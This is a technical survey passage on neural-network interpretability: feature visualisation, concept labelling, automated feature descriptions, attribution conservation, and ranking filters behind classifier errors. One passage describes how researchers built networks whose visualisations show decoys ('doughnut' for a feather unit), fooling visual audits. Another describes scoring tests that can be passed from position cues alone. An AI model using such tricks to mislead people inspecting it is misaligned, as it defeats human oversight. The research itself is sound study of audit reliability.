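For h2 = ReLU(2x1 − 3x2), the gradient is (2, −3) wherever the unit is on. If the inputs must stay between 0 and 1, gradient ascent raises x1 and lowers x2 until it reaches (1, 0), where h2 is 2. "x1 without x2" is a fair summary of what the unit detects. Starting from (1, 1) would fail, because the unit is off there and its gradient is zero.

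In image networks, this plain version tends to produce noise-like patterns. Researchers therefore maximise f(x) − λR(x), where R is a regulariser (a penalty on unnatural images) and λ sets its strength. They also shift and rotate the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns the unit still responds to after such changes build up. The final picture depends on the regulariser as well as the unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed regularisers may introduce biases from outside the network.

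The image with the highest activation isn't always the clearest one. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity, targeting a brain region that responds to faces. The most face-like image did not have the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing representative images by eye, which makes sense for illustration but lets the viewer's expectations influence the evidence.

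Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualisation can be unrelated to how a unit behaves on photographs. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. To do this, they added a circuit containing a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit passes on the feather signal when the classifier detects a photograph and the doughnut signal when it detects a synthetic image. When they gave every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 such a circuit, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

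A second trick, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that synthetic images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. The researchers gave a ResNet-50 extra units that stay inactive on natural images and respond only to extreme activations. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

These tricks matter mainly for audits of someone else's model, since few people would sabotage a network they want to understand. But Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They visualised the units in its last layer, each of which stands for a known class, and fed the visualisations back through the network. They compared the resulting activations in every layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes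 and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The visualisations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

The researchers accept that a difference in the earliest layers is unsurprising, since a synthetic image can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. They object that the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects, should agree but do not.

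They also proved that the highest and lowest points of a function don't determine its other values. For example, on inputs between 0 and 1, the small network's h2 and a different unit, ReLU(2x1 − 10x2), both have a maximum of 2 at (1, 0) and a minimum of 0, so a perfect visualisation would show the same thing for both. But on the input (1, 0.4), h2 is 0.8 and the other unit is 0. For neural networks in general, the proof rules out any guarantee that someone could tell from the visualisation even whether a unit's response to an input will be nearer to its maximum or its minimum.

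This is a worst-case result. For any unit there could be another with the same picture and different behaviour, but the proof doesn't show how often trained networks contain such misleading units. Measuring that takes experiments in which people use the pictures to make predictions.

### Real examples, and what people learn from them

A simpler way to label a unit is to run a large collection of images through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used such images as a baseline for synthetic ones. Participants saw images that activate a channel of InceptionV1 strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and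 92% of the time with real ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

Only ten people took part in that experiment, but a second one with 23 people gave the same pattern. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did not do significantly better on channels chosen for their clear visualisations than on randomly chosen ones, which weakens the suspicion that published examples are unrepresentative.

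Another supposed advantage of synthetic images is that they contain only what activates the unit. In photographs, a dog's eyes nearly always appear with a dog's face, so real examples may not reveal which of the two activates the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this advantage in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, using a task much like painting out the fisherman's fingers. Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and were asked to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

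Participants recruited online were right 60% of the time with no reference images and 67% of the time with synthetic ones. Real photographs, blurred photographs and a mixture of both kinds gave 66% to 67%. The images helped a little, but the synthetic ones showed no advantage over the others in isolating causes.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the earlier experiment, in which people choose between two photographs, to 767 units in nine networks. In every network, people chose correctly more often with real examples, at about 80%, than with synthetic images. The newest networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by taking the test photographs from the 99th percentile of each unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy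 fell sharply, and with synthetic images it was close to chance.

People therefore learn from these pictures what activates a unit most strongly, but much less about how it responds to other images. This is a serious limit for the 2024 proposal, because a weight's score over a whole training set comes largely from ordinary activations, which the usual pictures explain least well.

Even the high scores may partly come from the design of the task. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have had to guess, but they were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, probably because the weakly activating images were still on the screen and let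 them work out the answer by elimination. ResNet-50 had the higher score with the original images, 83% against 80%, but the vision transformer improved more over its baseline score with the mid-range images.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two tasks that participants couldn't answer by elimination. In the first, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to appear. In the second, they described the feature in their own words. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. For each test image, the researchers selected the three features that contributed most to the prediction, as measured by activation times gradient. The 2024 proposal is similar but ranks weights instead of features.

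The explanations combined a synthetic image, nine real examples and heatmaps showing where the feature appears in them. On a scale where 50 is chance, participants' clicks scored between 71 and 86 for the six vision transformers. People can often locate an important feature when they have several kinds of evidence, but their confidence is a poor guide to how well they do. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which scored lowest on both clicks and agreement between people's descriptions.

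### Matching units to labelled concepts

Human inspection is too slow for networks with thousands of units. Network Dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, labels units automatically by comparing them with a dataset in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. It works in four steps:

1. Run the marked images through the network and record the unit's feature maps.
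2. Apply a threshold, so that the unit counts as either on or off at each pixel.
3. For each concept, count the pixels where the unit is on and the concept is present, and divide by the pixels where at least one of these holds.
4. Give the unit the concept with the highest score.

The score is called intersection over union (IoU). Suppose a unit is on at 60 pixels, people have marked 80 pixels as "wheel", and 40 pixels are in both. The IoU is then 40 / (60 + 80 − 40) = 0.4.

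Network Dissection can only find concepts that someone has labelled in its dataset. If the dataset has no label for fingers, the unit that recognises fish by the fisherman's fingers will get another label or none. Later versions can label units that respond to unrelated things with combinations such as "cat OR dog". Colin and colleagues also object that the method equates matching a listed concept with being understandable to people.

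The scoring rule matters a lot. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to pets. The test set has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on the dogs and the cat.

| Description | Share of firing images that fit it (recall) | Share of fitting images on which the unit fires (precision) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
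| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that detects pets, the description "animal" has perfect recall although it is too broad, while "dog" and "cat" have perfect precision although they are too narrow. IoU is the only one of the three measures that is highest for "pet" alone. Researchers have often shown people a unit's top-activating images and asked whether a description fits them. This measures only recall, so it can't reveal that a description is too broad.

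Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring rules. They started with the correct concept for each unit, then either deleted half of the concept's labels at random or added enough wrong ones to double their number. A good rule should give a lower score in both cases. Only five rules passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, IoU and AUPRC. Recall failed because adding wrong labels never lowered it.

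They also checked how well each rule picks the correct description for units whose role is known, such as those in a classifier's last layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0, correlation scored 0.88 and recall 0.67. Correlation's score fell to 0.66 when they computed it on a sample of half top-activating and half random inputs, a common way to save effort.

Measuring correlation properly with human raters is expensive, because someone has to check every image for the concept. A companion study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), estimated the cost at about 600 dollars for one description of one unit. Its raters were also wrong about 13% of the time. If 10 images out of 1,000 contain a concept, such raters would find about 9 of them and wrongly report the concept in about 129 others.

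The researchers cut the cost of their study from an estimated $108,000 to $720 by showing raters the most informative images and weighting the answers by reliability. They then compared popular methods on two vision networks. A method that writes descriptions as weighted sums, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", produced the best ones, ahead of newer methods based on language models. A weighted sum can describe a unit with more than one role, and it predicts how strongly the unit will respond as well as whether it will.

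### Descriptions written by a model

Language models can describe what a feature detects without a fixed list of concepts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) divides the usual process into three stages: a model writes a description from examples that activate the feature, a test scores the description, and an average over many features gives an overall result. In a typical version, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gave a model up to five top-activating image and text samples and asked it to complete "this neuron activates for" in one short, specific sentence without hedging. Adding heatmaps of the network's attention typically improved the F1 score by about 0.2 in early results, which is modest evidence that information about the input helps label a unit.

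There are two main ways to score a description of a feature in a language model. In simulation, which OpenAI introduced using GPT-4, a model reads only the description and a new text, and predicts the activation at each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, which *NeuronScope* (2026) writes as:

Score(E) = Corr(â(x | E), a(x)) over held-out inputs x

E is the description, â the predicted activation and a the true one. Detection takes much less compute, because the model only has to predict whether the feature is active anywhere in the text. A variant called fuzzing marks some tokens and has the model classify whether they fit the description.

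Writing descriptions from top examples alone produces errors. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature that Neuronpedia, a public collection of such descriptions, labels as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which responds to material about the programming language Dart. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs, but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

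The labels used for checking can also be wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a manual review of 100 descriptions that an automatic judge had scored zero. Only about 28% were clear errors by the model that wrote them. In other cases, the reference label or the judge was wrong. For example, one feature responds to phrases such as "rather than", but its reference label describes technical terms. *DECODE* (2026) points out that these features have no true descriptions to compare with, and that different scores can conflict for the same description.

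A more basic problem is that some tests can be passed without reading the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The test software centres each positive example on the token with the strongest activation, so the centre token is almost always marked, while in negative examples it almost never is. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where 0.5 is chance. The language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838.

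Chen had to reconstruct the marks because the stored tests don't include them. When the marks in the negative examples were placed at random, the rule's score fell to 0.880 and it no longer clearly beat the models. But a rule that only counts the marks, regardless of position, still scored 0.969. Chen also found few signs that the language models exploit these cues, although very few test items could have revealed this. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the tests than against the descriptions.

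To remove the position cue, Chen cut passages from ordinary text at random points and used simulation. Over 49 features, a commercial scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled among features. An open model scored 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. This single-author preprint covers few features, but the contrast is large and appears with both scorers, so the descriptions contain real information. They still leave most of the behaviour unexplained, since a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activation.

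A description that predicts a unit's activations may not explain the unit's effect on the output. To interpret a weight, one has to combine descriptions of the two units it connects with the weight's sign and a test of how changing the weight affects later computation.

### Testing where a unit should stay silent

Several studies from 2026 put more effort into negative examples. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests each description on 20 passages that activate the feature and 20 that don't. In ten of the passages that don't, the activation rises but stays below the threshold. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses passages that activate a similar feature but not the one being tested. Two language models write the descriptions, and each tests the other's on separate articles. The study also compares 100 randomly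 chosen features with the 100 that do the most damage when set to zero. Research on what important weights detect would need this comparison, because descriptions that work for typical units may not work for the most important ones.

Another useful control is to shuffle descriptions among features, which shows whether a description fits its own feature better than descriptions of other features do. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applied this control to models that control robots, measuring how well descriptions distinguished video clips with high activation from clips with low activation. The real descriptions averaged 0.76, where 0.5 is chance, and beat shuffled ones in 11 of 12 cases. One description scored 0.97, but shuffled descriptions scored 0.92 on the same feature because many features in that task involve moving an object. Another scored 0.42, worse than chance. The paper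 treats the method as valid on average, but each description as a hypothesis.

When people will use a description, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes taking the share of new cases in which they correctly predict the model's behaviour with the description, and subtracting the share without it. In the test with covered photographs, the synthetic images raised the share of correct predictions by 7 percentage points.

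The invented car unit shows why silent cases matter for weights in particular. Its top-activating images all show upright cars, which fit both "windows and wheels" and "a window above a wheel". An upside-down car rules out the first description, because it has windows and wheels but the unit stays silent. A scrapyard with windows and wheels in both rows of the filter rules out the second. It contains a window above a wheel, yet the sum is 4 − 2 − 2 + 4 − 5 = −1. The scrapyard is the only one of these three scenes where the negative weights change whether the unit fires. Setting either of them to zero raises the sum to 1, which makes the unit fire.

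## How do attributions to weights, features and inputs fit together?

A unit labeled "wheel" keeps that label on every image, but the contribution of the unit and its weights changes between images. Combining labels with attributions therefore requires knowing how a weight's score relates to the scores of the units it connects and of the input pixels. For weight times gradient, this relation is exact and follows from the chain rule.

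### The same total at every layer

Suppose a weight w connects unit i to unit j. Let a be the activation of unit i, and let g be the rate at which the output changes with the weighted sum that enters unit j. Raising w slightly raises that sum by a times as much, so the gradient with respect to w is a × g, and the weight's score is:

score(w) = a × w × g

For the weight from x1 to h1 on the input (2, 1), this is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4.

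Unit i affects the output only through its outgoing weights, so the sum of w × g over those weights is the gradient of the output with respect to the unit's activation a. The weights' scores therefore add up to activation times gradient, a common feature attribution. If i is a pixel instead of a unit, the total is input times gradient, a common input attribution.

In a ReLU network without biases, the scores of the weights leading into a unit have the same total as the scores of the weights leading out. The incoming scores add up to g times the weighted sum. ReLU either passes that sum on unchanged, so that it equals the activation, or blocks it, in which case both totals are zero. The scores in each layer of a simple layered network therefore add up to the output. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) proves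 a general version of this conservation law that also covers convolutional layers and the skip connections of a ResNet.

In the table below, the four cells in the middle are the scores of the small network's first-layer weights. The row totals are the input attributions, the column totals are the feature attributions, and the number in the corner is the output.

| | Into h1 | Into h2 | Total for the input |
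|---|---|---|---|
| From x1 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| From x2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total for the unit | 6 | −1 | 5 |

Input x1 scores zero because its contributions through h1 and h2 cancel, so from the input attributions alone, the network would seem to ignore it. Adding the feature attributions doesn't help, because the totals don't determine how much each input contributes through each feature. If x1 had no connections and x2 contributed 6 through h1 and −1 through h2, every total would be the same. Only the weight scores distinguish the two cases, which is a good reason to include them.

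The pixel scores are sums of the weight scores, so some agreement between them is guaranteed. If the top-ranked weights start at the pixels that input attribution highlights, that overlap therefore doesn't independently confirm either method. Independent confirmation requires changing the weights or the image and running the network again.

Conservation also affects rankings. The scores in every layer add up to the same total, so a weight in a larger layer gets a lower score on average. In the small network, the average is 5/4 = 1.25 for the four weights in the first layer and 5/2 = 2.5 for the two in the second. Tanaka and colleagues found that pruning methods based on such scores remove far more from the largest layers, sometimes removing an entire layer. Ranking weights within each layer avoids mistaking this effect of layer size for a difference in importance.

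The four measures that Payne and colleagues use don't multiply by the weight, and their scores don't add up to pixel or unit scores in this way. Someone who ranks weights with one of them therefore needs a second score to connect the ranking to the image.

Ablation links weights to inputs more simply. Setting every weight that leads out of a pixel to zero has the same effect as setting the pixel to zero, because either change stops the pixel's signal. *From Weight Perturbation to Feature Attribution for Explaining Fully Connected Neural Networks* (Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou, 2026) uses a variant of this to score pixels. It returns the weights attached to a pixel to their values before training and measures how the output changes. This avoids blanking out pixels, which can produce images unlike any in the training data. On small networks that classified printed digits and clothing, the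 method was competitive, but an older method did best on each dataset.

### Biases and FullGrad

Adding a bias of 1 to h1 raises h1 from 3 to 4 and the output from 5 to 7. The four first-layer weights keep their scores, which add up to 5. The remaining 2 is the bias's score, 1 × 2. The score of h1 rises to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and the second-layer weights score 8 and −1, which also add up to 7.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that the output of any ReLU network splits in this way:

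output = sum of (input × gradient) + sum of (bias × gradient)

In the example, this is 5 + 2 = 7. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checked the identity numerically, and it held to within rounding error. The network must be in evaluation mode. Some networks switch off random units during training, so the terms would come from different versions of the network.

Real networks have more biases than those listed among their parameters. Batch normalisation, a common operation that rescales signals using averages stored during training, also adds a constant to each signal. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. Smooth non-linear functions add another kind of implicit bias. If such a function has a value of 0.8 and a slope of 0.5 at an input of 1, the slope accounts for 0.5 of the value and the remaining 0.3 counts as an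 implicit bias. An attribution that omits biases could therefore leave much of an output unexplained.

A high bias score doesn't mean the input is irrelevant. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the ReLU is off, so the output is 1, x scores zero and the bias outside the ReLU gets the full score of 1. But setting x to zero lowers the output to 0. The scores correctly describe the effect of small changes around x = 2, but not the effect of this larger change.

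Their method FullGrad displays the split as a single picture. It removes the signs from the map of input scores and from each filter's map of bias scores, rescales the maps to a common range, enlarges them to the size of the photograph and adds them up. The picture is no longer exact. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that it also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image.

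FullGrad did better than four other methods in two tests. Blacking out the pixels it ranked lowest changed a classifier's output least, and a classifier retrained on images without the pixels it ranked highest performed worst. But FullGrad did poorly at finding the pixels to erase to turn an 8 into a 3, which requires knowing which pixels count against the 3. A version that kept the signs of the scores did much better. Signs matter just as much when interpreting weights, since without them the scores of 4 and −4 for x1 would both look like support for the output.

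### Where in the image a weight was used

The network uses a convolutional weight at many positions, and the weight's gradient is a sum over them, so its score can be split by position. Srinivas and Fleuret show a map of what a filter's bias contributes at each position, and the same can be done for a weight.

A network applies a filter with weights 1 and −1, then ReLU, to the signal (3, 1, 0, 2). Its output is the sum of the three activations.

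| Position | Weighted sum | Activation | Share of first weight | Share of second weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The first weight's score of 4 consists of 3 from the first position and 1 from the second. At the third position the filter is off, so neither weight contributes. The two weights together account for the output of 3.

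In a first layer, the positions in such a map are pixels. In this example, the map also shows that the second element of the signal has an input score of zero because it adds 1 through the first weight and subtracts 1 through the second. In a deeper layer, the map only gives positions in the feature map below. Each of these depends on a whole patch of the image, so finding the pixels responsible requires tracing the score further back.

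### Tracing one channel back to the input

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, introduced, does this for one channel at a time. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output and distributes it backwards. Each unit passes its relevance to the units below in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum:

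relevance passed from j to i = (a × w / weighted sum at j) × relevance of j

The unit h1 has a relevance of 6 and a weighted sum of 3. Of that sum, 2 came from x1 and 1 from x2, so x1 receives 4 of the relevance and x2 receives 2. These equal the scores of the two weights, because a standard form of LRP equals input times gradient in ReLU networks without biases. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof of this. Many users of LRP choose modified rules for some layers, which breaks the exact match.

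CRP filters the backward pass by setting the relevance of every channel except one to zero at a chosen layer, then continuing down to the pixels. Tracing only h1 gives x1 a relevance of 4 and x2 a relevance of 2. Tracing only h2 gives them −4 and 3. The two maps add up to the ordinary input attribution of 0 for x1 and 5 for x2, but viewing them separately shows that x1 gets 0 because its relevance through h1 and h2 cancels out.

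The method can also stop at the layer below and add up the relevance passing between two channels. With the basic rule, this sum is the total score of the weights that connect them. In one network, a channel responded to animals on branches. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, its relevance came from lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. This is similar to how *Visualizing Weights* interprets a weight by looking at the channels at both ends, but it applies to a particular prediction.

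Achtibat and colleagues also choose a channel's example images by how relevant the channel is to a prediction, rather than by how strongly it activates. For example, in a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it, input attribution highlighted the watermark, and CRP identified the channels responsible. The images that activated these channels most suggested that they detect white strokes, while the images on which they were most relevant showed white strokes in written characters.

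The researchers then set the 20 most relevant filters to zero, one after another. The classifier became less confident but still recognised the safe, so the watermark helped but was not decisive. When they looked for other uses of one of these filters, they found that it also responded to watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops and can openers. It had legitimate uses too, such as detecting a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs. A description based only on the class "safe" would have missed these other uses.

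Similar activations don't imply similar roles, either. Four channels in another network all responded to buttons and keys. When the researchers traced their effects on the class "remote control", channels for round buttons supported it and a channel for keyboard layouts counted against it. For "laptop", the effects were almost reversed. The description "detects buttons" fits all four channels but doesn't predict which class each one supports.

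Achtibat and colleagues ran a user study to test whether the extra information helps. They trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it. Each group of 25 people saw explanations from one method and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction.

| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
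| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns, so input attribution combined with channel descriptions clearly beat input attribution alone. However, the participants knew which flaw to look for, and finding a known flaw is easier than discovering an unknown one. Those who saw integrated gradients did worst but were the most confident, at about 77%.

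### A combined procedure

CRP connects inputs to channels but doesn't rank individual weights. The steps below extend it to weights by adding the rankings and tests from earlier sections. They combine methods from different studies, none of which carried out the whole sequence.

1. **Rank.** Compute weight times gradient on a set of images, such as one class, and rank the weights within each layer. Keep positive and negative scores apart, so that they can't cancel between images.
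2. **Confirm by ablation.** Set the top weights to zero, singly and in groups, and discard those whose removal changes little.
3. **Unfold by position.** Find the images and positions that supply most of a weight's score, and trace them back to the pixels.
4. **Describe both ends.** Say what the upstream and downstream units respond to, with the weight's sign and its place in the filter. Use images chosen by relevance and images with ordinary activations, as well as the top-activating ones.
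5. **Predict.** State in advance on which held-out images the weight will matter and on which it won't, then run the network on them.
6. **Mask the indicated input.** Cover the region that the weight supposedly uses, and compare the effect with that of covering an equally large region elsewhere. Repeat this with the weight set to zero.
7. **Compare.** Put low-ranked and randomly chosen weights from the same layer through steps 3 to 6, without telling the people who write and judge the descriptions which weights are which.

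Ablation comes early in the process because gradient estimates become inaccurate when a unit switches off. In the signal example, the first filter weight has a score of 4, but setting it to zero lowers the output by only 3 because activations cannot fall below zero.

The filter also illustrates the later steps. We can reasonably describe it as responding wherever the signal falls from one element to the next, with the first weight supplying the higher value. This description predicts that raising the last element from 2 to 5 won't change the output, because it only makes a rise steeper. The output stays at 3, as predicted.

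Masking the first element, which the position map ranks highest, lowers the output from 3 to 1. Masking the last element has no effect. These results support the input attribution, but they don't show that the first weight carries the signal, because the element might have acted through other weights. When the first weight is removed, the output is 0 with or without the mask, so the first element acts only through that weight. In a large network, removing the weight is more likely to clearly reduce the mask's effect than to eliminate it.

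Comparing highly ranked weights with random ones tests whether the ranking helps to find meaningful weights. If people write equally convincing descriptions for the random weights, and those descriptions predict equally well, the ranking has not helped.

### When input attributions mislead

The procedure uses attributions to select what to examine, so their errors carry over into its results. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned by replacing its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and comparing the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels.

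When the researchers randomised the network's layers, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass to get cleaner pictures, did not change however many layers were randomised. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which does not use the network at all.

Maps from input times gradient and integrated gradients still showed the outline of the bird in the test photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But their signs were scrambled almost at once, and the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the pixel values. Position maps for weights have the same weakness because they multiply by activations, so one should keep their signs and check that the signs change when the layers above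 are randomized.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's outcome depends on the data. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. A method that fails the test may therefore still be useful on some tasks. Passing doesn't prove that a method's scores are right either, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

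Attribution scores can also mislead even when they add up perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing on some tasks. These tasks include identifying features that a model shouldn't rely on. A method is complete if its scores account for the whole output relative to a baseline, and linear if its attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions.

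In the small network, both units stay on along the path from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 5. With (0, 1) as the baseline, x1 scores 3 and x2 scores 0. Both attributions are complete, but the choice of baseline changes which input appears important.

The theorem shows that such methods can fail, but not that they usually do. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to test it, which can work better than many complex attribution methods. Steps 2, 5 and 6 of the procedure do this. If the attributions are poor, these steps will reject many candidates, but they won't find weights that the ranking missed.

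Correlated inputs make attribution difficult even in simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for groups of features can represent some very simple functions of one correlated group that scores for single features can't. This is a reason to mask whole regions of an image rather than single pixels. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

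Attributions can also change when the image barely changes. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, made 50 small random changes to each of 100 photographs and recorded the largest resulting change in the attribution map. One of their measures divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the photograph. On this measure, integrated gradients scored between 19 and 134 across six networks. Averaging over noisy copies of the image is a popular remedy, but on a ResNet-101 it raised the score from 30 to 102. A position map from a single image could be just as fragile, so it is worth recomputing the map on slightly altered copies of the image.

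*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) reduces noise by averaging over baselines along the path, which cuts the variance of the scores to a third. For a linear function, though, this also halves the scores. The standard deviation falls only to 58% of its former value, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the scores.

Myana and colleagues' own method, ERIG, scored between 0.8 and 4.9 on the same measure of stability. At each step along the path from the baseline to the image, it divides the change in output among the pixels in positive shares, giving more to pixels with large gradients. It ranked pixels only 0.44% better on average than the best existing methods, and the researchers warn that stability doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. Because the shares are positive, ERIG also can't distinguish pixels that support a class from pixels that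 count against it. On the small network, with a baseline of (0, 0) and the researchers' recommended setting, ERIG gives x1 about 0.001 of the output of 5, although removing x1 lowers that output by 3.

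## What has the combination shown in image classifiers?

Researchers had tried most steps of the combined procedure on image classifiers before Payne and colleagues suggested it in 2024, but none of the studies below carried out all of them. In the study closest to the proposal, *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022) searched for the filters behind a classifier's wrong answers, and then for the pixels that involve those filters.

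### Finding the filters behind an error

Levin and colleagues take gradients of the loss L, the number that training reduces. It is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. They turn the gradients into a score for each filter in three steps:

- weight score = |∂L/∂w|
- filter score = mean of the weight scores over all weights in the filter
- standardised score = (filter score − m) / s

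Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that filter's score over a large set of images. These must be images the network did not train on, because training has already pushed the gradients on the training images close to zero.

Without the third step, filters in early layers would top the list for almost every photograph. They respond to edges and textures, which occur everywhere, and their effects build up through the later layers. Suppose an early filter scores 0.30 on some image, with a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Its standardised score is 0.5. A deep filter that scores 0.05, with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, has a standardised score of 3. The deep filter ranks higher because its score is unusually high for that filter.

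Standardising also makes scores less dependent on scale than plain gradients are. Rescaling a filter by 10, as with h1 earlier, divides its score by 10 on every image, but it also divides m and s by 10, so the standardised score stays the same. Filters in the next layer can still change rank, because the rescaling affects only some of their weights.

The main test used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and all the validation photographs that it misclassified. For each photograph, the researchers set the highest-scoring filters to zero. Removing the top 100, about 0.4% of the network's filters, cut confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%. Removing 100 random filters cut it by about 7%, and removing the 100 lowest-scoring filters had no effect. Confidence in the correct class rose most after about 20 removals and then declined, presumably because the network uses some of the same filters to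 recognise it. The share of errors corrected peaked at 12%, with about 30 filters removed.

These results show that the ranking finds filters on which a particular wrong answer depends, but not that those filters are faulty. An appendix to the preprint, *Where do Models go Wrong?* (2021), reports that removing high-scoring filters also lowers the network's confidence on photographs it classifies correctly. The score therefore seems to pick out filters that matter for an image, whether or not the network classifies it correctly.

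In a second test, Levin and colleagues adjusted selected filters instead of removing them, using a single training step on a misclassified photograph. Adjusting the 150 highest-scoring filters corrected as many photographs as adjusting the whole network. It also corrected other photographs with similar lists of filter scores more often than adjusting random or low-scoring filters did. These photographs came from a separately collected test set, so the network had not been trained on their labels. The adjustments also introduced new errors, and the researchers present them as a check on the ranking, not as a way to repair networks.

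Photographs with similar lists of scores often share a cause of error. In one group, the network mistook beagles for basset hounds or basset hounds for beagles. These photographs show the dog from above or leave its legs out of the frame, which hides the main difference between the breeds. In the appendix's count over 20,000 photographs, on average 10.8% of a misclassified photograph's ten nearest neighbours were correctly classified, compared with 89.0% for a correctly classified photograph. Part of that gap is automatic, because the gradients of the loss shrink as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. The group of beagles and basset hounds is better evidence of a shared cause, because the size of the loss can't explain why the neighbours involve the same two breeds.

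### A shark that the network took for a killer whale

To connect the filters to the image, Levin and colleagues compute a map of pixels:

1. Choose the ten filters with the highest standardised scores.
2. Copy the full list of scores and multiply those ten entries by 100.
3. Measure the cosine distance between the real list and the altered copy, which depends on the angle between them.
4. Compute the gradient of this distance with respect to every pixel, and display its absolute value.

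A pixel is bright if changing it slightly would alter how strongly the ten filters stand out. The position maps in the previous section instead split a weight's contribution to the output. The pixels that affect a filter's loss gradient aren't necessarily the ones that activate the filter.

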